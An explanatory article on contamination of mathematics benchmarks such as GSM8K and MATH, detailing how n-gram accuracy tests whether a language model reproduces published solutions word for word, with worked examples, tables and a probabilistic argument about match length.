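# Consecutive n-gram accuracy as a test for memorised solutions in competition mathematics benchmarks

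## What is benchmark contamination, and why are mathematics benchmarks exposed to it?

Benchmark contamination, which some papers call leakage, is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and researchers use the share a model answers correctly as a measure of its ability. This measure depends on the questions being new to the model. If they were in the training data, a correct answer may come from skill or from recall, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

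Much of the work on contamination in mathematics concerns two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Both include full written solutions, which a test called n-gram accuracy uses to check whether a model can reproduce the benchmark's text word for word.

### How a language model predicts text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a sentence about the water of Walden Pond breaks off after "so beautifully", where "blue" and "clear" are likely continuations and "refrigerator" is not. Training runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. This procedure does not distinguish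 between learning English and learning one particular page. If a page appears often enough in the data, the model can learn to reproduce it. The ability to reproduce a particular text because it was in the training data is called memorisation.

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, so generating text requires a rule for choosing one. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which repeatedly adds the most probable token to the text. In an example from *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), the most probable token after "once upon a" is "time". Greedy decoding is convenient for testing because it involves no random choice. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "once upon a time" is a 4-gram if each word is one token.

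Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by a text that somebody else wrote. For a text of L tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is then 4, as if the model had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains the measure in this way, as an effective number of choices. A model that predicts every token with certainty scores 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly scores the size of the vocabulary. Low perplexity on a benchmark is a warning sign, though easy text also gets low perplexity.

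### What a benchmark item contains

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes GSM8K, OpenAI's set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that each take two to eight steps. OpenAI had contractors write the problems instead of scraping them from the web, told the writers not to reuse templates, and had other contractors solve the problems again as a check. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, is titled *Grade School Math 8K*. It lists 7,473 problems in the training split, which developers may use to teach a model, and 1,319 in the test split, which they should hold back for measuring it.

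In one GSM8K item, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total. The solution's first line is `Natalia sold 48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24 clips in May.` A second line adds 48 and 24 in the same style, and the item ends with `#### 72`. The double angle brackets are calculator annotations, which Cobbe and colleagues added by program so that a calculator could fill in each result while the model was generating a solution. Hardly anyone else writes arithmetic this way, so the notation is a fair sign that a text comes from GSM8K or something built on it.

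MATH is a harder benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*). Each problem has a step-by-step solution in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use, with the final answer inside a `\boxed{}` command. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different pairs he can choose. One yellow pair plus six pairs of different colours gives the boxed answer, 7. Answers follow strict formatting rules (5x and never 5*x, probabilities as simplified fractions, polynomials in descending order of degree) so that a program can grade them.

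Both benchmarks grade only the final answer. The worked solutions are included to teach models, but a memorisation test also needs them, because a correct solution can be worded in many ways and the benchmark file contains only one wording of each.

### How the text spreads

Contest problems are generally meant to be public. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many of the problems in MATH can be collected from the Art of Problem Solving forum (AoPS), where contestants post problems and discuss solutions. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,076,712 discussion threads from that forum and found a mathematical question in 478,337 of them. After removing overlaps with common benchmarks, they had about 652,000 question-answer pairs, nearly all of which went into a training set.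 Forum users leave out steps they consider obvious, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite each solution in more detail, which means the same solution may now circulate in several wordings.

They also compared forum questions with Numina, a widely used set of mathematics training data released in July 2024, and looked for shared runs of ten tokens. Of the questions posted between January and April 2023, 13.24% overlapped, compared with 6.88% of those posted between May and August 2024. We would expect this drop if older posts have had more time to reach training sets. But some of the 2024 posts are newer than Numina, so they can overlap with it only by chance or because people repost old problems.

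New contests are also exposed to contamination, though less severely. The MathArena project tests models on contests as soon as they take place. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) searched the web for earlier versions of the problems and found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in similar form, and 1 of the 30 from the February 2025 round of HMMT, a less prominent contest. Most of these were easier problems, and they hardly affected the overall results. *MathArena* also reports strong signs of contamination in many models for AIME 2024, and much weaker signs for HMMT, probably because fewer training sets include it.

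GSM8K was not originally on the web, but it is now a free download, and other researchers build new datasets from it that also go online. Developers also had an incentive to train on benchmark material. Good training data for mathematics used to be scarce, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, and developers who wanted a better score had few sources other than the benchmark's own material.

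### What counts as contamination

Xu, Wang and colleagues, who introduced n-gram accuracy, count an item from any split of a benchmark as leaked if it occurs in the data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They distinguish an input leak, where only the problem occurs, from an input-output leak, where both the problem and its solution occur. The difference matters for any test based on reproduction, because a model that has seen only the problem may be able to complete the problem statement but has had no chance to learn the wording of the published solution.

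The broad definition also covers training on a benchmark's training split, which is acceptable because the split exists for that purpose. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 disclosed that its training data included the training splits of GSM8K and MATH. Xu and colleagues accept this practice but object when developers don't disclose it, since readers then unknowingly compare a model that practised on this type of problem with one that did not. Training on the test split is more serious because it leaves the benchmark with no unseen questions to show whether the skill carries over to new problems.

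*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) follows this convention in an experiment where two models train on GSM8K questions, but only the one trained on test questions counts as contaminated. The "clean" model trains on 660 questions from the training split. The "contaminated" model starts from the clean one and trains further on a mixture that includes 660 test questions, which leaves 659 test questions unseen for comparison.

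The training and test splits overlap slightly. *Concise-9B* (2026), a report on training a reasoning model, compared its held-out problems with the problems used in training and discarded some, including MATH test problems that were near-duplicates of training problems. The same check for a smaller model in the series flagged 16 held-out MATH problems. A developer who uses only the training split can therefore still expose a model to a little of the test.

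None of these definitions refers to a model's benchmark score. Contamination may raise the score a great deal or hardly at all, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measures the size of this effect experimentally.

### Searching a corpus and questioning a model

N-gram overlap and n-gram accuracy are different methods for detecting contamination, despite their similar names. N-gram overlap is a search of a training corpus for runs of n words or tokens that also occur in the benchmark. The developers of GPT-3 searched for shared runs of 13 words, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) still follows their protocol. Papers often count n in words but sometimes in tokens, so the same n can mean different lengths of text.

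*ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which presents a training set of research-level problems, gives a careful example of a contamination check. The check reduces every text to lowercase words and numbers, then computes the share of 14-word runs in each benchmark problem that also occur in the training set. It also does this with 18-word runs. No benchmark problem shared a run of either length with the training set. To test the search, the check included 71 problems copied directly from the training set, and it found all of them. The method could not test benchmark problems too short to contain a full run (19 at 14 words, 51 at 18).

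Shorter runs avoid that gap but cause false alarms. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a search for matching eight-token runs flagged 3 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a sample from the MATH test split. On inspection, all three matches were stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that". Changing the run length does not help detect paraphrased problems, which may share no long run with the original.

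Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group under another Xu, ran the largest published search of this kind that covers mathematics benchmarks. In *Infini-gram mini*, they built a compressed index that made about 46 terabytes of text searchable. From each test question they took every 50-character stretch that starts at the beginning of a word, and counted how many of these stretches occur in the corpus exactly, including capitalisation. A question counts as "dirty" if at least 80% of its stretches occur in the corpus, and "clean" if less than 20% do. For benchmarks with more than 1,000 test items, they sampled 1,000.

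They searched the Pile, a training corpus with text up to 2020; DCLM-baseline, a set of filtered web pages up to 2022; and the Common Crawl Foundation's web crawls from early 2025. The percentages of dirty questions were as follows (MGSM is a multilingual benchmark made from GSM8K problems):

| Benchmark | Questions searched | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
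| GSM8K | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| MGSM | 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

These numbers are small, and some are uncertain. The 10% for AIME 2024 is only three questions. For GSM8K in the first 2025 crawl, the paper's detailed count is 76 dirty questions in 1,000, which would be 7.6%, not 5.5%. MATH-500 rises from 0.6% to 7.8% between two crawls made within the same three months, so the results seem to depend heavily on which pages the crawler visited. The zeros for AIME 2024 in the older corpora are expected because the contest had not yet taken place.

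Mathematics benchmarks also had a smaller share of dirty questions than benchmarks in most other subjects. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, were dirty, as were 40.1% of those in SQuAD, a reading test. This is some evidence that mathematics benchmarks are not unusually exposed on the open web. It is weaker evidence about models' training data, because developers add specialised collections to the web text, such as Numina, which includes material from GSM8K and MATH. A search of general web pages does not cover these additions.

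The rule checks only questions, so a dirty question may appear with or without its answer. Xu, Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the matches for all 24 of their benchmarks together. In DCLM-baseline, the question and the correct answer appeared together, as in the benchmark, in 82.6% of cases. In the first 2025 crawl the figure was 58%, and in another 30.2% the question appeared without the answer. GSM8K matches mostly belong to this last group because their main source was a Hugging Face dataset that pairs GSM8K questions with deliberately faulty solutions to test whether models can spot errors. The paper traces its AIME example to a page on the AoPS site that includes the correct answer.

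Even a perfect search requires access to the training corpus, and most developers of leading models do not release theirs. Finding a problem in a public crawl shows that a developer could have trained on it, but not whether any particular developer did.

To measure n-gram accuracy, a tester gives the model the beginning of a benchmark item and checks whether the next n tokens it writes match the original exactly. Despite its name, the test needs no corpus, only the model's output. Perplexity also requires the probabilities behind that output, which companies that offer a model only as an online service often don't release. Xu and colleagues include n-gram accuracy as a second measure partly because it still works on these closed models.

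## How is n-gram accuracy computed?

N-gram accuracy is the share of tested positions at which a model continues a benchmark text exactly as published. Xu and colleagues compute it in five steps:

1. Join the problem and its published solution with a single space, and split the result into tokens.
2. Choose K = 5 starting points between the second token and the end of the text.
3. At each starting point, give the model everything before that point as a prompt.
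4. Let the model generate n tokens by greedy decoding.
5. Score 1 if all n tokens equal the next n tokens of the original, and 0 otherwise.

The test used n = 5 and n = 10. Each prompt contains only original benchmark text, with no instruction to solve the problem or recite it. The model's earlier output is never included, so a mistake at one starting point does not affect the next.

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over all problems and starting points:

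$$\text{n-gram accuracy} = \frac{1}{SK}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{K} I\left(X^{(i)}_{s_{ij}:s_{ij}+n},\ \hat{X}^{(i)}_{s_{ij}:s_{ij}+n}\right)$$

S is the number of problems and K is the number of starting points in each. X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th problem joined to its solution, as a sequence of tokens. The prompt for the j-th starting point is the first s_ij tokens of that sequence, and the subscript s_ij : s_ij + n denotes the next n tokens. The hat marks tokens that the model generated. The function I equals 1 if the n generated tokens exactly match the n original tokens, and 0 otherwise. Both sums in the paper start from 0, which gives one problem and one starting point too many for a division by SK. This looks like a slip, and counting from 1 gives the average described in the text.

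Xu and colleagues drew 3,000 problems at random from each split, or took the whole split if it was smaller. They tested five positions per problem, which makes 15,000 positions for a sample of 3,000 problems and 6,595 for the smaller GSM8K test split. The resulting averages are fairly precise. For a score near 30% on 3,000 problems, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points if the positions are independent, and about 0.8 if the five predictions in a problem are always all correct or all wrong.

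With greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token it ranks first. Until its output differs from the original, the text before the next token is still the original text. So all n tokens match if and only if the model ranks each of the next n original tokens first, given the original text before it. A tester who can see these rankings can run the model once over the whole text and get the result for every possible starting point. If only the output is visible, the tester has to run a separate generation for each starting point.

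A token can rank first without being close to certain. Suppose a model gives each of five correct tokens a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding reproduces all five every time, but sampling tokens according to their probabilities would do so only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Xu and colleagues multiply token probabilities in the same way to explain why n-gram accuracy tends to rise as perplexity falls, though a match under greedy decoding depends only on whether each correct token ranks first.

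### A worked example

The following problem and solution are invented, in the style of MATH:

`What is the sum of the roots of $x^2-7x+10=0$? The quadratic factors as $(x-2)(x-5)=0$, so the roots are 2 and 5. Their sum is $\boxed{7}$.`

For simplicity, let every word, number, symbol and LaTeX command be one token, with any space belonging to the token after it. The problem then has 21 tokens and the solution 37, which makes 58 in total. Suppose we test three starting points in the solution with n = 5 and get these results:

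| Prompt ends with | Next five tokens in the original | Model's five tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `factors as $` | `(x-2)` | `(x - 2)` | 0 |
| `(x-5)=0$,` | `so the roots are 2` | `so the roots are 2` | 1 |
| `are 2 and 5.` | `Their sum is $\boxed` | `Their total is $\boxed` | 0 |

The score for this problem is 1/3. In the first row, the model put spaces around the minus sign. LaTeX ignores spaces inside a formula, so both versions print identically, but the tokens for the minus sign and the 2 differ. In the last row, the model wrote "total" instead of "sum", and the four tokens that did match add nothing to the score.

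The test is deliberately strict because an equivalent solution in different words is not a sign of memorisation. Skill can still produce some hits, however. In the second row, the prompt already contains the factorisation, so "so the roots are 2" is a natural continuation for any model that can find the roots from it.

### The average and the count for each problem

The average describes a model's behaviour on the whole benchmark. For a single problem, a tester counts the hits among its starting points, so with K = 5 the result ranges from 0/5 to 5/5. Xu and colleagues first suggest that a problem is suspicious if it has hits at a majority of its starting points, but when they count suspicious problems, they include only those with 5/5. A flagged problem is one with a hit at every starting point.

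Two models can have the same n-gram accuracy but very different numbers of flagged problems. Suppose both are tested on 100 problems. The first gets exactly one hit on every problem, perhaps at a stock phrase. The second gets five hits on 20 problems and none on the other 80. Both have an n-gram accuracy of 20%, but the first has no flagged problems and the second has 20. We would expect the second pattern if a few of the problems had been in the training data many times.

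A model can score 5/5 without being able to recite the whole solution. Five runs of five tokens cover at most 25 tokens, which is 43% of the short example above and 10% of a 250-token text. The test also gives the model the correct preceding text at each new starting point. To test whether the model can write out the solution from the problem alone, a tester has to let it generate the whole solution.

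### Where the starting points fall

Xu and colleagues "uniformly sample" the starting points from the interval between 2 and the length of the text, which could mean random draws or even spacing. Even spacing gives the same points every time, but with random draws a problem might score 5/5 in one run and 4/5 in the next, unless the tester fixes the draws in advance.

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) spaced the starting points evenly when they adapted the test for models trained on translated benchmarks. Their pseudocode places five points, with the first after two tokens and the last at the end of the text. In the 58-token example, the points would come after tokens 2, 16, 30, 44 and 58.

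The first and last starting points both cause problems. At the first, the prompt is only the two tokens "What is", and the model has to continue with "the sum of the roots". So many questions begin with "What is" that even a model that has memorised this one has almost nothing to identify it by. Xu and colleagues start from 2 so that the model has some context, but two tokens are barely better than none. Some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also add a start-of-text marker at the beginning. If the tester's code counts that marker as a token, the prompt shrinks to "What".

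Nothing is left to predict after token 58, so the pseudocode as printed compares the model's n tokens with an empty list, and the last starting point is always a miss. No problem can therefore score more than 4/5, and the average cannot exceed 80%. The highest n-gram accuracy that Yao and colleagues report is 73.34%, for a model they had deliberately trained on the benchmark's test questions. This is consistent with a ceiling of 80% but doesn't prove one, since the code they ran may differ from the pseudocode. Xu and colleagues do find problems that score 5/5, so their last starting point probably comes earlier.

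If one of the five starting points can never produce a match, it multiplies every average by 0.8. Comparisons between two models on the same benchmark remain valid, because both lose the same proportion, but no problem can meet the 5/5 condition for flagging. An early starting point with almost no context has a similar but milder effect, since some memorised problems will miss 5/5 merely because they open with common words.

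The trouble at the end is easy to avoid by putting the last starting point n tokens before the end. In the example, this is after token 53 for n = 5 and after token 48 for n = 10. If any starting points are closer to the end, the code can skip them, count them as misses or compare only the tokens that remain. The last option makes a hit easier. At the beginning, a tester could put the first starting point after a full sentence or some numbers specific to the problem. A published score should come with these positions, since nobody can reproduce it exactly without them.

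### Other choices that change the score

With greedy decoding, a model that matches ten tokens from a starting point has also matched the first five, so 10-gram accuracy can't exceed 5-gram accuracy when both use the same starting points. A longer match is also harder to produce without having seen the text. If the last starting point depends on n, as suggested above, the two scores cover slightly different positions.

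Increasing the number of starting points, K, makes each problem's result less coarse. With K = 5, the result can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. But adding points to the existing ones can lower the number of flagged problems and never raise it, because each new point is another chance for the model to miss. A count of flagged problems at K = 5 is therefore not comparable with one at K = 10. Without access to the model's rankings, doubling K also doubles the number of generations.

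Because Xu and colleagues join the problem to the solution, some starting points fall inside the problem. In the 58-token example, two of the five evenly spaced starting points do. For a long word problem with a two-line solution, most would. Correct predictions at these points may reflect only a leak of the problem text, so a high score on the joined text does not by itself show that the model has memorised the solution. To test only the solution, a tester can include the whole problem in every prompt and place all the starting points after it.

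Because n-gram accuracy is computed on the joined problem and solution, it also depends on which part the model was trained to predict. Developers who fine-tune on pairs of problems and solutions may train the model to predict only the solution, which gives it no direct practice at predicting the problem's wording. Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to predict either the full text or only the solution, then compared its n-gram accuracy on the original text and on reworded copies. Accuracy fell more between the original and reworded text after training on the full text. Perplexity, which they computed only on the solution, changed more after training on the solution alone.

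Xu and colleagues join the question and answer with a single space when they compute n-gram accuracy, but with the marker "Answer: " when they compute perplexity. The training data might have a line break or a different label there instead. An n-gram that crosses the join could then count as a miss even if the model has memorised all the text on both sides.

Models split text into tokens differently, so five tokens can cover different amounts of text. For example, the GSM8K solution about Natalia's clips contains `48/2=24`. A tokenizer that keeps these numbers whole splits this into five tokens (`48`, `/`, `2`, `=` and `24`). One that splits numbers into digits produces seven, and the first five are only `48/2=`. At n = 5, the first model therefore has to produce the result of the division, while the second does not. The starting points also differ, because the tester counts them in tokens.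 A difference of a few points between models with different tokenizers therefore means little. Defining the starting points and targets in characters would be fairer, but less directly connected with how the models work.

With a closed model, the tester may not know where the token boundaries are. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a prompt that ends in a space can produce a token split that was rare in the training data. The tester therefore has to choose carefully where to cut the text, and compare strings instead of tokens.

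The test works best on a base model, which is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model may respond to a half-finished solution as if it were a request for help and start a new explanation. This counts as a miss even if the model has memorised the solution. Sending the text in chat format rather than as plain text makes such a reply more likely.

*OlympicArena* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad problems from several disciplines, applies n-gram accuracy to available base models or text-only chat models related to the systems it evaluates. It flags a problem only if every predicted n-gram is correct. Using these related models makes the test more likely to work, but it can miss benchmark solutions that a developer added during instruction tuning, because the base model was not trained on them.

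### Looser scores

Exact match will often fail if a developer trained on a reworded or reformatted copy of a benchmark. Xu and colleagues therefore also count problems using two looser scores, edit-distance similarity with a cut-off of 0.9 and ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.75. A problem counts only if its score is above the cut-off at all five starting points.

The edit distance D(A, B) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns string A into string B. The paper defines the similarity as this distance divided by the length of the longer string. But that quantity is 0 for two identical strings and 1 for two strings with nothing in common. Taken literally, a cut-off of "above 0.9" would accept almost complete mismatches and reject perfect copies. The cut-off makes sense only if the similarity is

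$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = 1-\frac{D(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

where |A| is the number of characters in A. The paper's description of scores above 0.9 as "indicating substantial similarity" also points to this version. The public repository for the method, *BenBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), repeats both cut-offs in its introduction but gives no formula there. Anyone who reimplements the score from the paper should check that two identical strings get 1.

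ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of units that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the two texts have equally many units, the score is the length of that sequence divided by the number of units. The units are usually words, but one could also use the model's tokens. The two near misses from the worked example show how much this matters. The last row of the table adds a third case, in which the model gets a root wrong:

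| Original | Model's output | Edit similarity | ROUGE-L on tokens | ROUGE-L on words split at spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(x-2)` | `(x - 2)` | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| `Their sum is $\boxed` | `Their total is $\boxed` | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| `so the roots are 2` | `so the roots are 3` | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The change of spacing doesn't affect the printed formula, but it fails on all three scores. If we split at spaces, its ROUGE-L is 0, because `(x-2)` is one word and `(x - 2)` is three words, none of which match it. The synonym passes if we count tokens, but if we count words it scores exactly 0.75 and just misses the cut-off. The wrong root passes on every score because it changes only one of 18 characters.

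For mathematics, this is nearly the opposite of what a tester would want. A changed number may mean that the model has learned the usual phrasing of such solutions rather than this particular solution, while a tester can infer very little from extra spaces. Removing optional spaces from the LaTeX before an exact comparison would accept the first row and still reject the third. The looser scores are more useful on prose, where a 20-character string can have one wrong character and still pass the edit-distance cut-off.

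ROUGE-L and edit distance also require more output than exact match. Exact match fails at the first wrong token, so the tester can stop there. The other two depend on what the model writes next, so the tester can't compute them by reading the rankings in a single pass.

### Versions for other benchmarks

Other researchers have kept the basic idea but changed the text the model must reproduce. Yao and colleagues joined each question to its answer choices instead of a worked solution. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) had the model generate a whole answer option instead of n tokens.

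Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau and colleagues (2024), in *CodeMMLU*, used the original formula outside mathematics. CodeMMLU is a set of nearly 20,000 multiple-choice questions about programming. Its makers took some of the material from existing coding benchmarks, rewrote it as multiple-choice questions and added wrong options written by language models, partly to reduce the risk of contamination. They then measured 5-gram accuracy on their own benchmark and on two others, CodeScope and CodeApex. In per cent, the scores were:

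| Model | CodeScope | CodeApex | CodeMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 25.1 | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B v1.5 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 24.9 | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 13.1 | 6.5 |

All four models score lowest on CodeMMLU. This is weaker evidence of the benchmark's reliability than Nguyen Manh and colleagues suggest, because the three benchmarks contain different kinds of text, and some text is easier to continue even for a model that has never seen it. Program code in particular is full of fixed phrases. The perplexities in the same paper suggest a large difference in predictability. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, perplexity is about 7 on CodeScope and about 1,419 on CodeMMLU. A model with perplexity that high will rarely match five tokens in a row. Contamination of CodeScope could explain part of the gap, but so could unusual wording or formatting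 in CodeMMLU, and raw n-gram accuracy cannot separate the two.

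## Why does a longer exact match point more strongly to memorisation?

A model may match five tokens of a published solution because it has memorised the solution or because those tokens were easy to guess. A lucky guess becomes less likely as the match gets longer, because the published solution is only one of many correct ones. The argument has three premises:

1. There are many ways to word a correct solution.
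2. Skill at mathematics makes a correct solution more likely, but doesn't single out the published wording.
3. Exposure to the published text does make that wording more likely.

If these are true, exposure explains a long exact match much better than skill does.

### How much the wording can vary

To see where a model has a real choice of words, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-8B solve the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. For each of more than a million tokens in its answers, they computed the entropy

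$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where p_v is the probability that token v comes next. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, and about 0.69 if it is split evenly between two. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which leaves practically no choice. For one token in five, it was above 0.672, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss or more.

The uncertain tokens were often words that connect one step to the next, such as "thus", "since" and "suppose". The most predictable tokens completed a word or part of a formula. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan the solution. Many of the rest are variations in phrasing or calculation that don't change the line of reasoning. Two solutions can therefore follow the same steps and still differ in wording every few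 tokens. Published solutions are terser than a reasoning model's output, though, so their wording may vary less.

The argument is less convincing for formulas, because a model can also predict their exact text through mathematical skill. After `48/2=`, it needs only arithmetic to predict `24`. A match inside a calculation is therefore poor evidence of memorisation, and weaker than a match that runs through several connecting words.

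Reproducing a mistake in the published text is even stronger evidence of memorisation, since skill would tend to correct it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Baidu's base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base received some solved examples and one new problem, and kept writing after its answer. It produced the next four problems in the benchmark, in order, with their reference solutions, none of which was in the prompt. It also reproduced a typo in the original, "examble". The model probably trained on the benchmark file or a complete copy of it, since someone quoting a single problem on a web page has no reason to include the next four.

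### Counting the plausible continuations

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, ask what evidence would convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer had trained on a particular text. The evidence must have a low false positive rate, meaning it would rarely implicate a model trained without the text. They argue that most tests, including those based on how well the model predicts the text, have a false positive rate that nobody can establish. Establishing it would require retraining a large commercial model without the text, and outsiders don't know what else was in the training data.

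They make an exception for long verbatim reproduction, where a rough bound is available:

$$\text{false positive rate} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

Here |𝒫| is the number of prompts the tester tries and |𝒰| is the number of plausible continuations. If a model has never seen the text and all the continuations are about equally likely, it produces the published one with probability 1/|𝒰|, and each further prompt gives it another chance. Reproducing the continuation of "1 2 3 4" proves nothing, because practically only one is plausible. The opening of a newspaper article has countless plausible continuations, so a model is much less likely to match the published one by chance.

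N-gram accuracy keeps the numerator of this fraction small, because each target has only one prompt, fixed in advance. But the denominator can also be small, because the prompt is the text immediately before the target, which narrows down what can follow. As a rough estimate, suppose that one token in five has two equally good options and the rest have only one. There are then 2 plausible continuations of five tokens, 4 of ten, 64 of thirty and 1,024 of fifty. The bound on the false positive rate therefore falls from 50% at five tokens to 25% at ten, 1.6% at thirty and 0.1% at fifty.

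This is why research on memorisation generally uses longer targets. Zhang and colleagues give 50 tokens as an example of a sufficiently long target, and say the text should also have high entropy. Their assumption that continuations are equally likely is doubtful for mathematics, where one phrasing is often far more common than the others. If the published solution uses the common phrasing, a model that has never seen it will match it more often than it would if all continuations were equally likely.

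### Multiplying token probabilities

A more direct way to see the effect of length is to multiply probabilities. The probability that a model samples a whole n-gram is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

$$p(x_{s+1},\dots,x_{s+n}\mid x_1,\dots,x_s)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}p(x_{s+k}\mid x_1,\dots,x_{s+k-1})$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model gives each token of an unseen solution a probability of 0.8 and each token of a memorised one a probability of 0.98. The probability of an n-token match is then 0.8ⁿ for the unseen solution and 0.98ⁿ for the memorised one. The likelihood ratio, 0.98ⁿ/0.8ⁿ, is how many times more probable a match is if the model has memorised the text.

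| n | Probability of a match, unseen | Probability of a match, memorised | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a matched solution is memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 441 | 98% |

The ratio grows by a factor of 0.98/0.8 = 1.225 with every token. The probability of an exact match falls as n increases for both memorised and unseen text, but it falls much faster for unseen text.

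The last column uses Bayes' rule to give the probability that a solution is memorised after one match, assuming that the model has memorised 10% of the solutions. Take 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are memorised. At n = 10, about 82 of the memorised solutions match, and so do about 97 of the 900 others (900 × 0.107), so 46% of the 179 matches come from memorised solutions. In terms of odds, a match multiplies the initial 1 to 9 by 7.6, giving 7.6 to 9. At n = 30, about 55 of the memorised solutions match and only one of the others does.

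In this example, a ten-token match therefore doesn't settle whether the model memorised the solution, even though such a match is nearly eight times more likely if it did. The result also depends on the share of solutions assumed to be memorised. If that share were only 1%, the chance that the model had memorised a given solution would be 7% after a ten-token match and 82% after a thirty-token match.

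Researchers who study memorisation usually know that the text they are testing was in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls it widely accepted that a greedy match on known training data is evidence of memorisation. Someone testing a benchmark usually has no access to the training data, so the match has to serve as evidence both that the model saw the text and that it memorised it.

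### Sampling and greedy decoding

The product above applies to a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities, but n-gram accuracy uses greedy decoding. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines the two cases separately. Under sampling, a text has some probability of appearing, while under greedy decoding the output either equals the target or doesn't.

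The numbers in the table therefore make sense as frequencies over many starting points, not as the chance of a match for one model at one starting point. A value of 0.33 would mean that a third of five-token runs in unseen solutions match. Likelihood ratios work the same way with frequencies, but a tester has to measure the frequencies on seen and unseen text rather than calculate them from token probabilities.

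A model's 5-gram accuracy can be much higher than its perplexity would lead us to expect. Xu and colleagues report that Mistral-7B has a perplexity of 2.41 on the solutions in the MATH test split. This corresponds to a typical probability of 1/2.41, or about 0.41, per token, so five such tokens in a row would have a probability of about 1.2%. The model's measured 5-gram accuracy on that split is 32.08%. Qwen-14B has a perplexity of 1.44, which gives 16% by the same calculation, but its measured accuracy is 61.37%.

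Some of this difference may arise because the perplexity covers only the solutions, while n-gram accuracy also covers the problems. But greedy decoding also picks the top-ranked token, however low its probability. A few very improbable tokens can also raise the perplexity of a whole text, although they prevent a match only in the n-grams that contain them.

Greedy decoding can also miss text that a model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, a model whose training data is public. When prompted with the first 50 tokens of a training text, the model reproduced the next 36 tokens exactly. The 37th token of the original ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and never returned to the original text. Every later token would have ranked first if the model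 had continued from the correct text. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens, the model produces all 50 tokens in 16.2% of attempts, an average probability of about 0.96 per token.

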